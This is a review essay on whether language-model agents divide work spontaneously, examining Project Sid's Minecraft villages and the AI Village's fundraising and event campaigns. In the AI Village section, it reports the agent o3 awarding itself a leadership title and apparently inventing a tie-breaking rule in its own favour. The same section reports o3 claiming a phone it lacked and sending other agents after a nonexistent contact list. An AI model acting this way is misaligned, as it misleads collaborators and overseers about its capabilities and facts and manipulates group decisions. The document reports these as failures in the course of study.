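# Spontaneous role specialization among language-model agents with a shared goal

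## What counts as spontaneous role specialization?

Spontaneous role specialization is the tendency of language-model agents with a shared goal to settle into different kinds of work without being told who should do what. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. In Project Sid, a simulation in Minecraft, villagers became farmers and guards. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, agents split fundraising and event planning among themselves. How to interpret such cases depends on what caused the agents to specialize. If they divide the work by responding to one another, the division is a property of the group, and an observer who inspected each agent separately would miss it. If the division comes from the prompts or from differences between the underlying models, an observer could find its source before the agents interact.

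### How a language-model agent works

Each agent is built on a base model, which is a trained language model such as a particular version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights. In the experiments relevant here, the weights then stay frozen, so nothing the agent does changes them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write a call to the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a and keeps nothing for the next call. Anything an agent seems to remember must therefore be in p. The model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action.

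A program called the scaffold assembles that text, passes it to the model, carries out the action the model returns, and repeats the process. The scaffold, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, includes the prompt templates, the tools, the memory system and the order in which agents take turns. Kozobarich describes this loop in the AI Village in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each session opens with a prompt that describes the agent's identity, the Village, the available tools and the current goal, followed by recent chat, the agent's memory file and a little of its recent computer use. The agent reasons about what to do and takes one action, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. If an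 agent spends Monday writing to donors, its only record of that work on Tuesday is what it wrote in the file and whatever remains in the recent chat.

Many scaffolds also include a persona prompt, which gives the agent a character, some traits or an occupation.

One refinement matters for everything later. A model's output is a set of probabilities, and the program usually draws the next piece of text from them at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how much randomness it allows. The action of agent i is then

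$$a_i \sim f_{\theta_i}(p_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights and the symbol ~ for the random draw. Two agents can act differently because their weights differ, because their contexts differ, or because the draw came out differently. There is no fourth place for a difference to hide, unless the tools themselves carry out the same action differently for each agent.

### Roles, specialization and division of labor

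The vocabulary for role specialization comes largely from the study of social animals. Fewell and Bronstein (2025), in *Mutualism and division of labour*, call an individual specialized to the extent that it concentrates on one of the tasks open to it. A group has division of labor to the extent that its members specialize in different tasks. A role is a recurring kind of work that one agent does more than the others do.

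These can come apart. Suppose three agents have to raise money for a charity, and the campaign needs a donation page, social-media posts and emails to possible donors. Here are three ways they might spend Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday:

| Group | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Specialized agents? | Division of labor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-up | email, email, email | email, email, email | email, email, email | yes | no |
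| Rotation | page, posts, email | posts, email, page | email, page, posts | no | only within each day |
| Lasting split | page, page, page | posts, posts, posts | email, email, email | yes | yes |

In the pile-up, every agent is as specialized as it could be, but nobody builds the page. The agents also have no roles, because none does more of any task than the others. The rotating group finishes all the work. Its division of labor looks perfect on Tuesday, but by Wednesday evening each agent has done the same mix of tasks. Biologists call this task sharing. Fewell and Bronstein give a possible example, the purple-crowned fairy wren, whose breeders and subordinates share equally in the group's tasks. Because these properties don't always occur together in practice, *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasp colonies, computes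 one index for how well the individual predicts the task, another for how well the task predicts the individual, and a third for overall division of labor.

Language models readily produce something close to the pile-up. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compares teams on a set of hard mathematics problems with and without the prompt sentences that assign roles such as planner and executor. With those sentences, every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. Without them, the figure was at least 84.6% for all three models tested. Most of the change came from the planner, which seldom offered an answer when roles were assigned but nearly always did otherwise. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt without roles also asked each agent for its current best answer, which comes close to telling them all to answer.

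Agents can also change roles from one task to the next. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let eight agents choose their roles afresh for each task and counted 5,006 different role names. That count may exaggerate the turnover, because an agent could call itself a risk analyst on one task and a compliance reviewer on the next while doing much the same work on both. An agent's declared role, which is the job it says it has in chat, plans or stated goals, can therefore differ from its enacted role, which is the job its logged actions and outputs show.

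### Three conditions for the strong claim

A group has spontaneously specialized only if no one assigned the jobs, the agents differ in what they do, and the differences last.

The condition about assignment often has no yes-or-no answer. A prompt that includes "you are the treasurer" plainly fails it. But a persona prompt might describe an agent as a retired accountant, and a goal might mention a page, posts and emails, which gives three agents three jobs to choose from. Van Duijn and colleagues place assigned roles and open-ended simulation at two ends of a spectrum, and note that design choices influence the outcome from the start even at the open end. Spontaneity is best treated as a matter of degree and judged from the full prompt.

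The differences must appear in the roles agents actually perform, and they must exceed what chance would produce. Fewell and Bronstein's definition requires specialization to be non-random. This requirement matters in small groups. If three agents each picked one of the three fundraising tasks at random every day, they would cover all three on about two days out of nine, so observing an even split once is weak evidence of specialization.

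A split that persists is unlikely to be luck. If the same three agents picked blindly again the next day, the chance of a neat split followed by exactly the same split is below 1%. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, a simulation study of insect workers, measures persistence by comparing how often a worker stays in the same task from one time step to the next with how often it would do so by chance. The score is near 1 for workers that stick to a task, near 0 for workers that switch at random, and negative for workers that switch more than chance predicts.

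There is no general rule for how long a role must last to count as specialization. Fewell and Bronstein's examples of division of labor include both bees that temporarily collect pollen instead of nectar and lions, whose hunting roles last far longer. For language-model agents, one natural milestone is whether the role survives into a new session, when most of the context is gone but the memory file remains.

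### Where lasting differences could come from

At least eight things could make one fundraising agent the emailer and another the page builder:

- The wording of the goal. The same text reaches every agent, so by itself it cannot make identical agents differ. It can supply the menu of jobs, however.
- The persona prompt. "You are outgoing" may be enough to put one agent in charge of posting.
- The base model. This source exists only in a mixed group, whose agents run on several base models. In a homogeneous group all agents run on one.
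- Starting position or tools. The only agent with a working email account will send the emails.
- Turn order. Whichever agent acts first takes the page, and the next one finds it taken.
- Chance, in the random draw of text or in the environment.
- Individual memory. An agent whose notes record thirty emails to donors is a likely author of the thirty-first. Such a process is path-dependent: early events, possibly accidental ones, make later events of the same kind more likely.
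- Response to other agents. An agent notices that nobody is posting and begins to post. This requires some peer visibility, meaning that an agent can see, in one form or another, what the others are doing.

A homogeneous group with identical prompts needs symmetry breaking, something that makes otherwise identical agents choose differently. Without it, they can get stuck. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of one model collect colored balls at the same time without talking. With randomness turned off, the copies kept reaching for the same ball and never finished. Labeling one Leader and the other Follower did not help. With randomness on, they chose different balls on some steps, but not reliably.

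Different prompts can produce lasting differences in agents' positions within a group, even when the agents have the same weights. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), all agents ran on one GPT model and differed only in the role their system prompt gave them, such as Explainer or Verifier. Explainers generally gained more influence over the group's communication over time, and two other pairs of roles showed the same kind of gap. This case doesn't meet the condition of no assignment, because the prompts assigned the roles.

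Memory seems to shape an agent's behavior about as much as persona does. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed fifty agents with personas and self-written memories on three invented social platforms, gave them no goal, and ran the same world ten times from the same start. They then gave saved copies of agents another agent's persona prompt or accumulated memory. Across twenty pairs, either change moved the recipient's measured behavior about 60% of the way toward the donor's, with memory slightly ahead. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of one total, presumably because the memory carries traces of the persona under which the donor wrote it. These agents had no common work to divide, so the result is about the sources of individual behavior and applies to division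 of labor only by extension.

The ten runs also help separate recurring patterns from chance, since a single run can't show whether a pattern would happen again. Alisch and colleagues found that some of the same pairs of agents became regular correspondents in several worlds, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would predict. With other base models and other sets of personas, pairs recurred no more often than sociability would predict.

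Outside such experiments, the sources of specialization are usually hard to separate. *OpenLife* (2026) follows six agents on four base models over several months. One became the hub that the others addressed most, another became the connector that addressed others most, and a third stayed at the edge. The base model may well explain part of this, since the agent at the edge ran on a small local model. But it can't explain everything, because the hub and another agent that did not become the hub both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only one group of six, there is no way to tell how much of the rest came from separate memories, chance, or the agents' responses to one another.

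### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call such roles emergent, a word that scientists and philosophers use in different ways (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Emergence*). In research on agents, it can mean that nobody assigned the roles or that interaction between the agents caused them. Van Duijn and colleagues combine the two meanings when they describe roles that are "not assigned, but emerge from the interaction itself". A reader can check whether anyone assigned the roles by reading the prompts and code, but whether interaction caused them is disputed.

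The causal meaning has a long philosophical history. In a 1925 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* entry, C. D. Broad held that the characteristic properties of a whole cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation. Work on agents uses a weaker definition. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for collective behavior that cannot be fully explained by analyzing the agents alone or their environment alone. They connect this to an old debate in psychology about how much of a person's behavior comes from character and how much from the situation.

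*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures whether the present state of the whole group carries information about its future that the individual agents do not carry separately. In the main experiment, ten agents each guessed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all adjust in the same way overshoot together, so the group needs some to compensate for others. Giving the agents personas produced stable differences between them, but these differences complemented each other in pursuit of the target only when the prompt also told the agents to think about what the others might do. Lasting differences between agents therefore do not establish that they are coordinating. Because a change of prompt brought about the coordination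 here, interaction and prompts are not entirely separate explanations for specialization.

Language-model agents complicate the causal question further because they already know so much from training. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, where simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where the complexity comes from complex inputs or environments. Molecules are an example of the first, while agents whose base models have trained on many descriptions of charity campaigns fit the second much better. van Duijn and colleagues warn that emergence can be hard to tell apart from retrieval, since a norm that a group of agents converges on may be new or may come from the training data. Training could easily supply the idea that a campaign has a writer, a publicist and someone who contacts donors, but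 it does not explain why agent 2, out of three identical agents, became the publicist.

For the fundraising group, the causal question is what each agent would do if it worked on the same goal alone. If agent 1 still builds pages, agent 2 still posts and agent 3 still writes emails, the division of labor comes from their individual habits. If all three send emails when alone and take on different tasks only when they can see one another, interaction caused the division. This kind of experiment, which removes one ingredient to see whether the effect disappears, is called an ablation. El Kandoussi (2026) ran one on a group chat in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* and took the near-absence of social behavior in isolated agents as confirmation of emergence, although an agent on its own has nobody to agree with or lead.

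## What did Project Sid's villagers do, and what had they been told?

Two years before El Kandoussi, the company Altera placed larger groups of agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. The agents took up professions that nobody had assigned. When the researchers removed the part of each agent that kept track of the other agents, the professions lost their variety and no longer lasted. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) concluded that the agents had specialized autonomously. They also published the agents' prompts, and several lines in those prompts could have produced part of the result.

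### How the villages worked

Each village had 30 agents and ran for 20 minutes, which is one day of game time. Ahn and colleagues compared four kinds of village and ran three simulations of each:

- Normal. The agents' goal was to survive together and create an efficient village.
- Ablated. The goal was the same, but the agents lacked the social awareness module, the part of the scaffold that interprets what others say and do.
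- Martial. The goal was a military society with advanced technology and strong defenses.
- Artistic. The goal was a village with thriving culture, architecture and art.

All the agents had the same traits and the same memories of nearby places. They probably all ran on GPT-4o, the only base model that did well when the team tested agents alone in Minecraft. If so, differences between base models can't explain any of the roles.

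Altera's scaffold, PIANO, runs ten modules at once. One produces speech, for example, and another carries out skills such as mining. The modules share a record of the agent's state, and a central module makes the main decisions from a filtered selection of that record. An agent got its role in four steps:

1. The agent builds up profiles of other agents' goals and intentions.
2. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the scaffold puts those profiles into a prompt, together with the agent's name and traits, the community goal and the agent's current subgoal. The model answers with one subgoal, which Ahn and colleagues call a social goal.
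3. The agent sees this social goal when it forms its next intention, and the scaffold translates the intention into actions in the game.
4. After the run, GPT-4o reads the logged social goals in rolling sets of five and names a role for each set.

At that pace, an agent reconsiders its social goal between 120 and 240 times in a run, and a set of five goals covers less than a minute. The procedure measures the roles agents declared, because GPT-4o received their plans, not their actions.

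### What the villagers did

In the normal villages, GPT-4o identified roles including farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith. Agents there differed from one another and mostly kept their roles, while those in the ablated villages resembled one another and kept changing roles. Ahn and colleagues measure the variety of roles with entropy, which is higher when a village has more roles and its agents are spread more evenly across them. They plot the entropies without giving the numbers, so the direction of the effect is easier to judge than its size.

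Some of that variety may come from how GPT-4o labeled the agents. The agent labeled an engineer kept planning to improve farming techniques, for instance with an automated farm, and the one labeled an explorer was looking for unusual items for the village museum. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that these two could just as well have been labeled a farmer and a curator. But ambiguous labels would inflate the variety in every village, so they don't obviously explain why the ablated villages had less of it.

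The villagers took on different roles when the community goal changed. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the martial villages, and curators and collectors appeared only in the artistic ones.

To find out whether agents acted on their roles, the researchers counted the game actions that went with each label. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and fishers crafted rods and boats. Most actions belonged largely to a single role, though guards and builders both crafted fences. In 2024 it was not certain that agents would follow their own plans. Ahn and colleagues describe how an agent can promise someone a pickaxe and then go exploring, because separate modules chose its words and its action.

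Still, the action counts are weaker evidence of specialization than they look. The researchers normalized them within each role and across roles to correct for very common and very rare actions. Suppose farmers and guards both chopped wood in 95% of their actions, and the rest involved seeds for farmers and fences for guards. After normalization, farmers would appear to specialize in seeds and guards in fences, although the two groups had done nearly the same work.

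The counts also group actions by role, not by agent. An agent that farmed for ten minutes and then stood guard for ten would add to both rows, and the chart would not show that it had switched. The result therefore shows that agents with a farming goal tend to farm, but evidence of whether any one agent specialized for long has to come from the declared roles. Ahn and colleagues show no action counts for the ablated villages, so we don't know whether the work there was as uniform and changeable as the stated goals.

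### What the prompts contained

The appendix includes a sample agent, Loyd, and the prompt that generated social goals. Together they contain at least seven details that could have shaped the villagers' roles.

| What Altera gave the agents | Result it could help explain |
|---|---|
| An instruction to keep the current subgoal until it is done | Roles last |
| A ban on building and on choosing to be a builder | Agents think of subgoals as occupations |
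| The trait of preferring to work solo | Agents avoid jobs that others are doing |
| The trait of telling others what they are doing | Agents know one another's jobs |
| Summaries of what other people are doing | Agents make different choices and can fill gaps |
| Locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave with ores | Farmers, miners and gatherers appear |
| The community goal | Martial and artistic villages have different roles |

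The instruction about subgoals matters most, because it requires the persistence that the researchers went on to measure. It reads, "Keep the same subgoal unless you dont have one or its already been accomplished." An agent can finish mining enough planks for a shelter, but the sample farmer's goal, to focus on farming so that the village has a stable food supply, has no end point, so an agent that followed the instruction would farm until the simulation stopped.

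The examples in the appendix look much like agents following instructions. Ahn and colleagues print five consecutive goals for each of several agents. The engineer and the explorer each repeat one sentence word for word all five times, and the farmer's goal changes only from focusing on farming to continuing to focus on it. Even the agent they chose to illustrate a changing role switches only once, from farming to gathering, and then states the same gathering goal four times in a row.

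Variety also doesn't require agents to respond to one another. If each of 30 agents picked one of six jobs at random and kept it, there would be about a 97% chance that every job was filled. The village would look diverse and stable for the full 20 minutes even if no agent noticed any other. Language models rarely choose so evenly, though, and 30 copies with the same prompt might all choose farming.

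The two personality traits, which all the agents shared, may have helped lead them to choose different roles. An agent that prefers to work alone has a reason to do something else if it reads that its neighbors are farming, and it can read more about their work if they announce what they are doing. If the traits had this effect, the prompt and the interaction between agents would both have contributed to the specialization.

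The ban on building probably reflects a practical problem, since Ahn and colleagues say that their agents' poor spatial reasoning hampered the construction of buildings. But the prompt tells an agent not to "choose to be a builder", which suggests that a subgoal is a choice of occupation. Builders still appear in the action counts. Perhaps some agents ignored the ban, or perhaps GPT-4o labelled agents as builders when they were collecting building materials.

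Many of the jobs available to the agents correspond to places in their memories. Those places may also have influenced which jobs they chose, since the farmland was about 40 blocks from Loyd's starting point and the pasture about 250. Location had a large effect in the team's solo tests, where all agents had the same instructions to explore and gather items. Some found fewer than 5 kinds of item in half an hour and others found 30 to 40, mainly because they started in different surroundings. In the specialization experiment, all the agents started in the same village, so differences in location could have less effect.

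Fishers, guards and artists had no place of their own in those memories. These roles more likely came from what the base model had learned about villages, or about Minecraft, whose computer-controlled villagers include farmers and fishermen. Ahn and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation, writing that their simulations can't show societies inventing things such as democracy or money from scratch because the agents run on models trained on existing human knowledge. The same reasoning applies to professions, though they don't mention them there.

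The effect of the community goal is the easiest to establish, because only the goal differed between the normal, martial and artistic villages. Altera asked for strong defenses or a thriving culture, and the agents took up suitable occupations, such as scout and curator, that it had never mentioned. The comparison therefore shows that the goal influenced which occupations appeared, but it can't explain how 30 agents with the same goal came to choose different ones.

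Ahn and colleagues hold that specialized roles should emerge through interaction and experience, "without explicit direction or constraints". The experiment falls short of that standard, since the instruction to keep a subgoal is a direction and the ban on building is a constraint. But while the prompt encouraged agents to have a job and keep it, it didn't assign particular jobs, such as farming to Loyd or guard duty to a neighbor.

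Prompts that steer the outcome are common in this kind of research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of social behavior, judged that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the result. Among studies of collaboration and division of labor that gave enough information to assess, 27.8% limited the prompt to the essential context and the available actions, compared with 46.7% of all studies.

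### Could the instruction alone explain the persistence?

The ablation is the best answer to these doubts, provided the ablated agents were also told to keep their subgoals. They certainly wrote social goals, because GPT-4o inferred their roles from those goals. But Ahn and colleagues print only one version of the prompt and don't say whether the ablated agents received it with just the section about other people left empty, or whether removing the module changed it in other ways.

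If the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the instruction alone can't explain why roles persisted, because agents in both kinds of village had it and only those with the social module kept their roles. Knowing about others must also have contributed. Perhaps agents with that knowledge settled on open-ended occupations, while agents without the module chose errands such as fetching wood, finished them and moved on, as the instruction allowed. Or the goals of agents without the module may have been so general that GPT-4o gave different labels to nearly identical sets of five goals. The instruction could still have been necessary. Without it, the normal villagers might have kept changing jobs too, and Ahn and colleagues report no run that left it out.

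If removing the module also removed the instruction, or kept the agent's current subgoal out of the prompt, then the villages differed in more than what agents knew about their neighbors, and the instruction alone could explain the persistence. This is plausible, since another ablation in the same report removed the social, goal and grounding modules together. For the specialization experiment, however, Ahn and colleagues mention removing only social modules, which suggests that the rest of the prompt was unchanged, though they don't confirm this.

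The loss of variety is easier to understand. Thirty agents with the same model, traits, goal and memories, and no information about one another, have very similar contexts and should give similar answers. Profiles of other villagers make those contexts differ, because agents meet different neighbors at different times. One agent may read that the village has plenty of farmers and decide to mine. But any text that differed between agents might also make their choices vary, whatever its content. Giving agents profiles from another village would test this. If the roles stayed just as varied, the agents were not filling gaps in their own village.

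### Thirty villagers, not a thousand

Popular accounts often attribute the professions to a much larger society than the one in which they appeared. Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes a thousand agents that divided labor, with some farming and others building or trading. Altera's own announcement, *What is Project Sid?*, may have encouraged this, because it lists societal roles among the subjects the company explored and then mentions simulating tens, hundreds and even thousands of agents.

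Ahn and colleagues measured how professions emerged only in the 30-agent villages. For larger societies, they analyzed a single run with 500 agents, tracking how popular themes and a parody religion, Pastafarianism, spread. Those agents had randomly generated personalities, except for 20 priests whom the researchers had primed to make converts. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server, and some agents stopped responding at times.

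Altera also assigned some of the roles in the best-known stories. In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed Robert Yang, the company's chief executive, about a run in which villagers planted torches to guide lost neighbors home. The mayor had called for a search party, and the mayor's son, a convert to the pasta religion, combined it with a pasta party. Yang calls the episode completely emergent, and the torches may well have been the agents' own idea. But he also says that the team had told one agent it was the mayor and should run the town, and another that it was the pasta priest and should spread its religion.

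The setup of the taxation experiment, in which 25 agents paid taxes and voted on changes to the tax law, also included occupations. The sample citizen is Builder_Axel, whose first trait is "You are a builder" and who starts with planks, logs and stone. One agent in these simulations, the guard, repeatedly stayed beside the community chests while the others were away gathering resources. It was probably acting on an occupation it had from the start rather than taking up the role spontaneously.

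Researchers have also mixed up the experiments. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) credit Project Sid's large populations with spontaneous role specialization and give the project's time horizon as four hours. That figure matches Altera's study of relationships among 50 agents with distinct personalities. The villages with professions ran for 20 minutes, which is too short to tell whether a farmer would still be farming the next day.

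Project Sid also ran only three simulations of each village, and Yang told Mitchell that runs from the same starting point can turn out quite differently. The contrast between normal and ablated villages may still hold, since group-level patterns can be steadier than individual histories. When Alisch and colleagues ran their social-media world ten times, 32 of 37 measures of the whole world were stable. This is only weak evidence that Project Sid's results would be stable too, because Alisch's agents had no goal and ran on a different base model.

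No one appears to have published a replication of the specialization experiment. Altera, now Fundamental Research Labs, has turned to office software, including an agent that works in Excel. Akkil and colleagues ran simulated societies for 15 days, long enough to see whether roles last, but they gave each agent a role in its system prompt, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. Their study therefore can't show whether the agents would have specialized without assigned roles.

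## Who did what in the AI Village's charity and event campaigns?

The AI Village has run every weekday since April 2025, long enough for a role to last through a weekend or even a change of goal. Nobody gave the agents jobs in its early campaigns, and outsiders can check some of their work through records such as donation pages. But almost every agent runs on a different base model, so differences between models could always explain who did what.

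### How the Village worked

AI Digest, a charity that tries to show people what current AI can do, runs the AI Village. It gave each of the first four agents a computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat, where anyone watching online could also post. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the agents' scaffolds as nearly identical, with small differences such as a few extra instructions about clicking for agents on Google's Gemini models.

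Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, discussed the first two campaigns in *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Staff stated each goal once, in the chat, and the system prompt did not repeat it, but the agents still pursued each goal for about 30 days. Binksmith described no instruction like Project Sid's to keep the same subgoal, so if an agent stuck to one job for weeks, something else probably caused it.

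### The 2025 charity campaign

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. Over about 30 days, at two hours a day, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. AI Digest swapped in newer models as companies released them, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed from start to finish. Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, describes what each agent did:

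| Agent | Time in the campaign | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All 30 days | Donation page, Twitter, press release, forum post, public question session |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Until day 23 | Attempts at much the same jobs |
| o1 | Until day 13 | Reddit |
| GPT-4o | Until day 12 | Little, because it kept pausing itself |
| GPT-4.1 | From day 12 | Reports and documents that mostly went unused |
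| o3 | From day 13 | Images |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | From day 23 | A way to share image files |

Tekofsky traces only one of these jobs, o1's, to an explicit agreement. The agents decided to split the social media platforms among themselves, and o1 became the Reddit ambassador. It wrote comments to earn karma, a score based on other users' votes, so that it could later post in relevant forums, but Reddit suspended it as a bot before it did. The agents never carried out most of the agreed split, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept up a working social media campaign, on Twitter.

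Tekofsky, who works on the project, came up with the other role descriptions afterwards. AI Digest had 60 hours of footage on five channels, so it generated automatic summaries and looked for patterns in those. Tekofsky's statement that o3 specialized mostly in a single task is a judgment based on the summaries. Nobody has published a count of o3's actions by type.

Even in Tekofsky's account, the group looks more like one capable agent with several less effective colleagues than a team of specialists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to set up a donation page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was successfully setting one up. Agents also duplicated one another's donation tracking. Staff influenced the division of work too, by urging the agents to stop writing so many documents and asking GPT-4.1 to go back to sleep because it was getting in the others' way.

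The surviving outputs support part of this story. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* is in the name of Claude Sonnet, and the addresses of both donation pages in the campaign's closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, also contain that name. But two agents had that name until day 23, so we need Tekofsky's account to establish which of them built the first page. The donation totals are even harder to attribute, because a donation counts toward the page's owner even if another agent or the livestream brought the donor there.

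### The 2025 event

The agents' second goal, which combined their own idea with a suggestion from Twitter, was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they divided the work within hours. GPT-4.1 wrote the story in the chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made art, and o3 began looking for a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a budget it had made up.

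Four agents had taken complementary jobs without instructions from staff, though it isn't clear whether they negotiated the split or each started on something independently. The arrangement soon broke down. Staff replaced GPT-4.1 within about a week, first with o4-mini and then with Claude Opus 4. Gemini never managed to share its first-day art, which staff found on its computer after the event.

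#### Who looked for a venue?

Finding a venue was o3's main task. In 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Opus, which arrived later, sent four. Sonnet began negotiating with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500, and Opus suggested asking the Oakland library. When someone needed to phone the library, o3 insisted that it could, although it had no phone.

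Emails are only part of a venue search, however. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes o3 searching the city parks department's websites for free spaces. By time spent, o3 might well have been the venue specialist, even though it wasn't the agent that contacted most of the venues. The search ended when staff told the agents to stop searching and pick a park, and o3 immediately chose Dolores Park.

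By then o3 also had the title "ops lead". Binksmith recalls that o3 gave itself the title while the agents were discussing their roles, and then readily told the others what to do. The podcast's host describes a vote on the position, in which o3 apparently invented a rule that broke a tie in its own favor.

#### The imaginary contact list

The others did take direction from o3, with bad results. It told Sonnet to look up a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and all four agents then spent four days trying to recover its contents. Visitors repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox, but the list it produced consisted of the other agents and AI Digest's help desk.

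In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to this, and blames the agents' readiness to agree with one another. The agents had also written the false claim into their memory files. This is the clearest case in the two 2025 campaigns of agents changing their work in response to one another, and it put all four of them on the same job.

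#### Who found the host?

The agents also needed a person to run the event in the park. Opus emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both said yes. Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered and became the host. Opus and Sonnet had done the same job in parallel, and AI Digest doesn't credit the ops lead with either attempt.

Twenty-three people came to hear the story on June 18. The summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 puts attendance at about 25, and the accounts also differ over who did what. AI Digest's recap credits Sonnet with making the slides, but Binksmith, speaking from memory, thought it was Opus. Opus did rewrite a slide during the performance, so both may have worked on them. Anyone assigning each agent a single role has to choose between such accounts or check the logs.

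#### Which roles carried over?

Sonnet's Twitter work is the best example of a role that lasted. Sonnet opened the account during the charity campaign, later used it to promote the event and find the host, and eventually had over 400 followers and more than 100 posts. Those followers were a reason for Sonnet to keep the job, since another agent would probably have had to build an audience first.

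o3 made images for the charity campaign, then looked for venues for the event. Its base model was the same and its memory file carried over, but these didn't keep it in the same role when the goal changed. Gemini, which had worked on file sharing, made the first art for the event.

### Newer agents try again in 2026

In April 2026, a more capable group of agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the previous total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest. People who followed the agents had been the main donors in 2025. By 2026 they could no longer write in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The smaller total is therefore poor evidence about how well the agents divided the work.

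The agents did somewhat different things. Claude Opus made the donation page and a promotional video. GPT-5.4 had a Twitter account with barely ten followers and kept searching the Village's history to monitor events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote marketing strategies and posted on a message board for agents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong. Kimi K2.6, which joined in the last days, achieved little.

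Tekofsky attributes some of these differences to model family, with Sonnets good at social media and GPTs bad at it. But Sonnet 3.7 had a Twitter audience that could chat with the agents, and GPT-5.4 didn't. The loss of human interest that explains the drop in donations could also explain why GPT-5.4 had fewer followers.

The most lopsided figure comes from ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, where Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. This commenting was not a distinct kind of work, because most of the group's promotion that year was aimed at other AIs. Agents also overlapped within a single site, the Effective Altruism Forum's site for bots, where accounts named claude sonnet 4 6 bot and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) both promoted the campaign.

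Kozobarich also noticed the agents converging on a worry that people wouldn't trust a fundraiser run by AI. They put more effort into making the campaign verifiable than into reaching donors. Rules against contacting strangers made outreach harder for all of them, which may explain some of this shared preference.

People also continued to influence the agents after the chat was closed to visitors. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and suggested that the agents build a game. GPT-5.4 then published the campaign on YouTube. Someone who saw only the outputs might have concluded that it had chosen to become the group's video publisher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that drove one of the fundraisers, wrote this summary, and AI Digest warns that it may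 contain mistakes.

#### The June 2026 event

Staff gave the next event to four agents and hired help for them. Schiavo, the volunteer from 2025, was now the assigned human organizer. She signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did.

AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, also a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, contains a clearer example of agents claiming separate jobs than any from 2025. On the day of the event, Gemini 3.5 Flash took charge of removing test entries from a web page where guests would post. GPT-5.5 wrote a fallback script to be used only on request, and Claude Opus 4.8 was to be the first to handle any bugs.

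That evening Flash removed the test entries, but Opus noticed two remaining spam posts. Flash was paused and couldn't respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been following the conversation from another chat room, hid the posts. Gemini saw a job that nobody was doing and did it, which is the behavior that explanations based on interaction depend on. But it helped with only one task, so this doesn't count as a role.

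The same agents also duplicated work several times that day. In one case, Opus wrote a one-page guide for two human helpers, and Flash immediately announced the same file because it had written one too.

A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, joined four days before the event and became the tester. It worked through the materials as an imaginary shy guest and found, among other problems, an activity station where a guest on their own had no way to proceed. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* attributes this role to the newest agent having the least attachment to the plans. Arrival time could plausibly break the symmetry between agents, but Fable 5 was also the only agent on its base model, so the effects of timing and model can't be separated.

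### The second half of 2026

From July 6 to November 6, the Village had no shared goal, as staff had given each of 22 agents a different one. AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs* describes agents that disproved mathematical conjectures, wrote a serial or ran a newspaper, but staff had assigned most of them those jobs.

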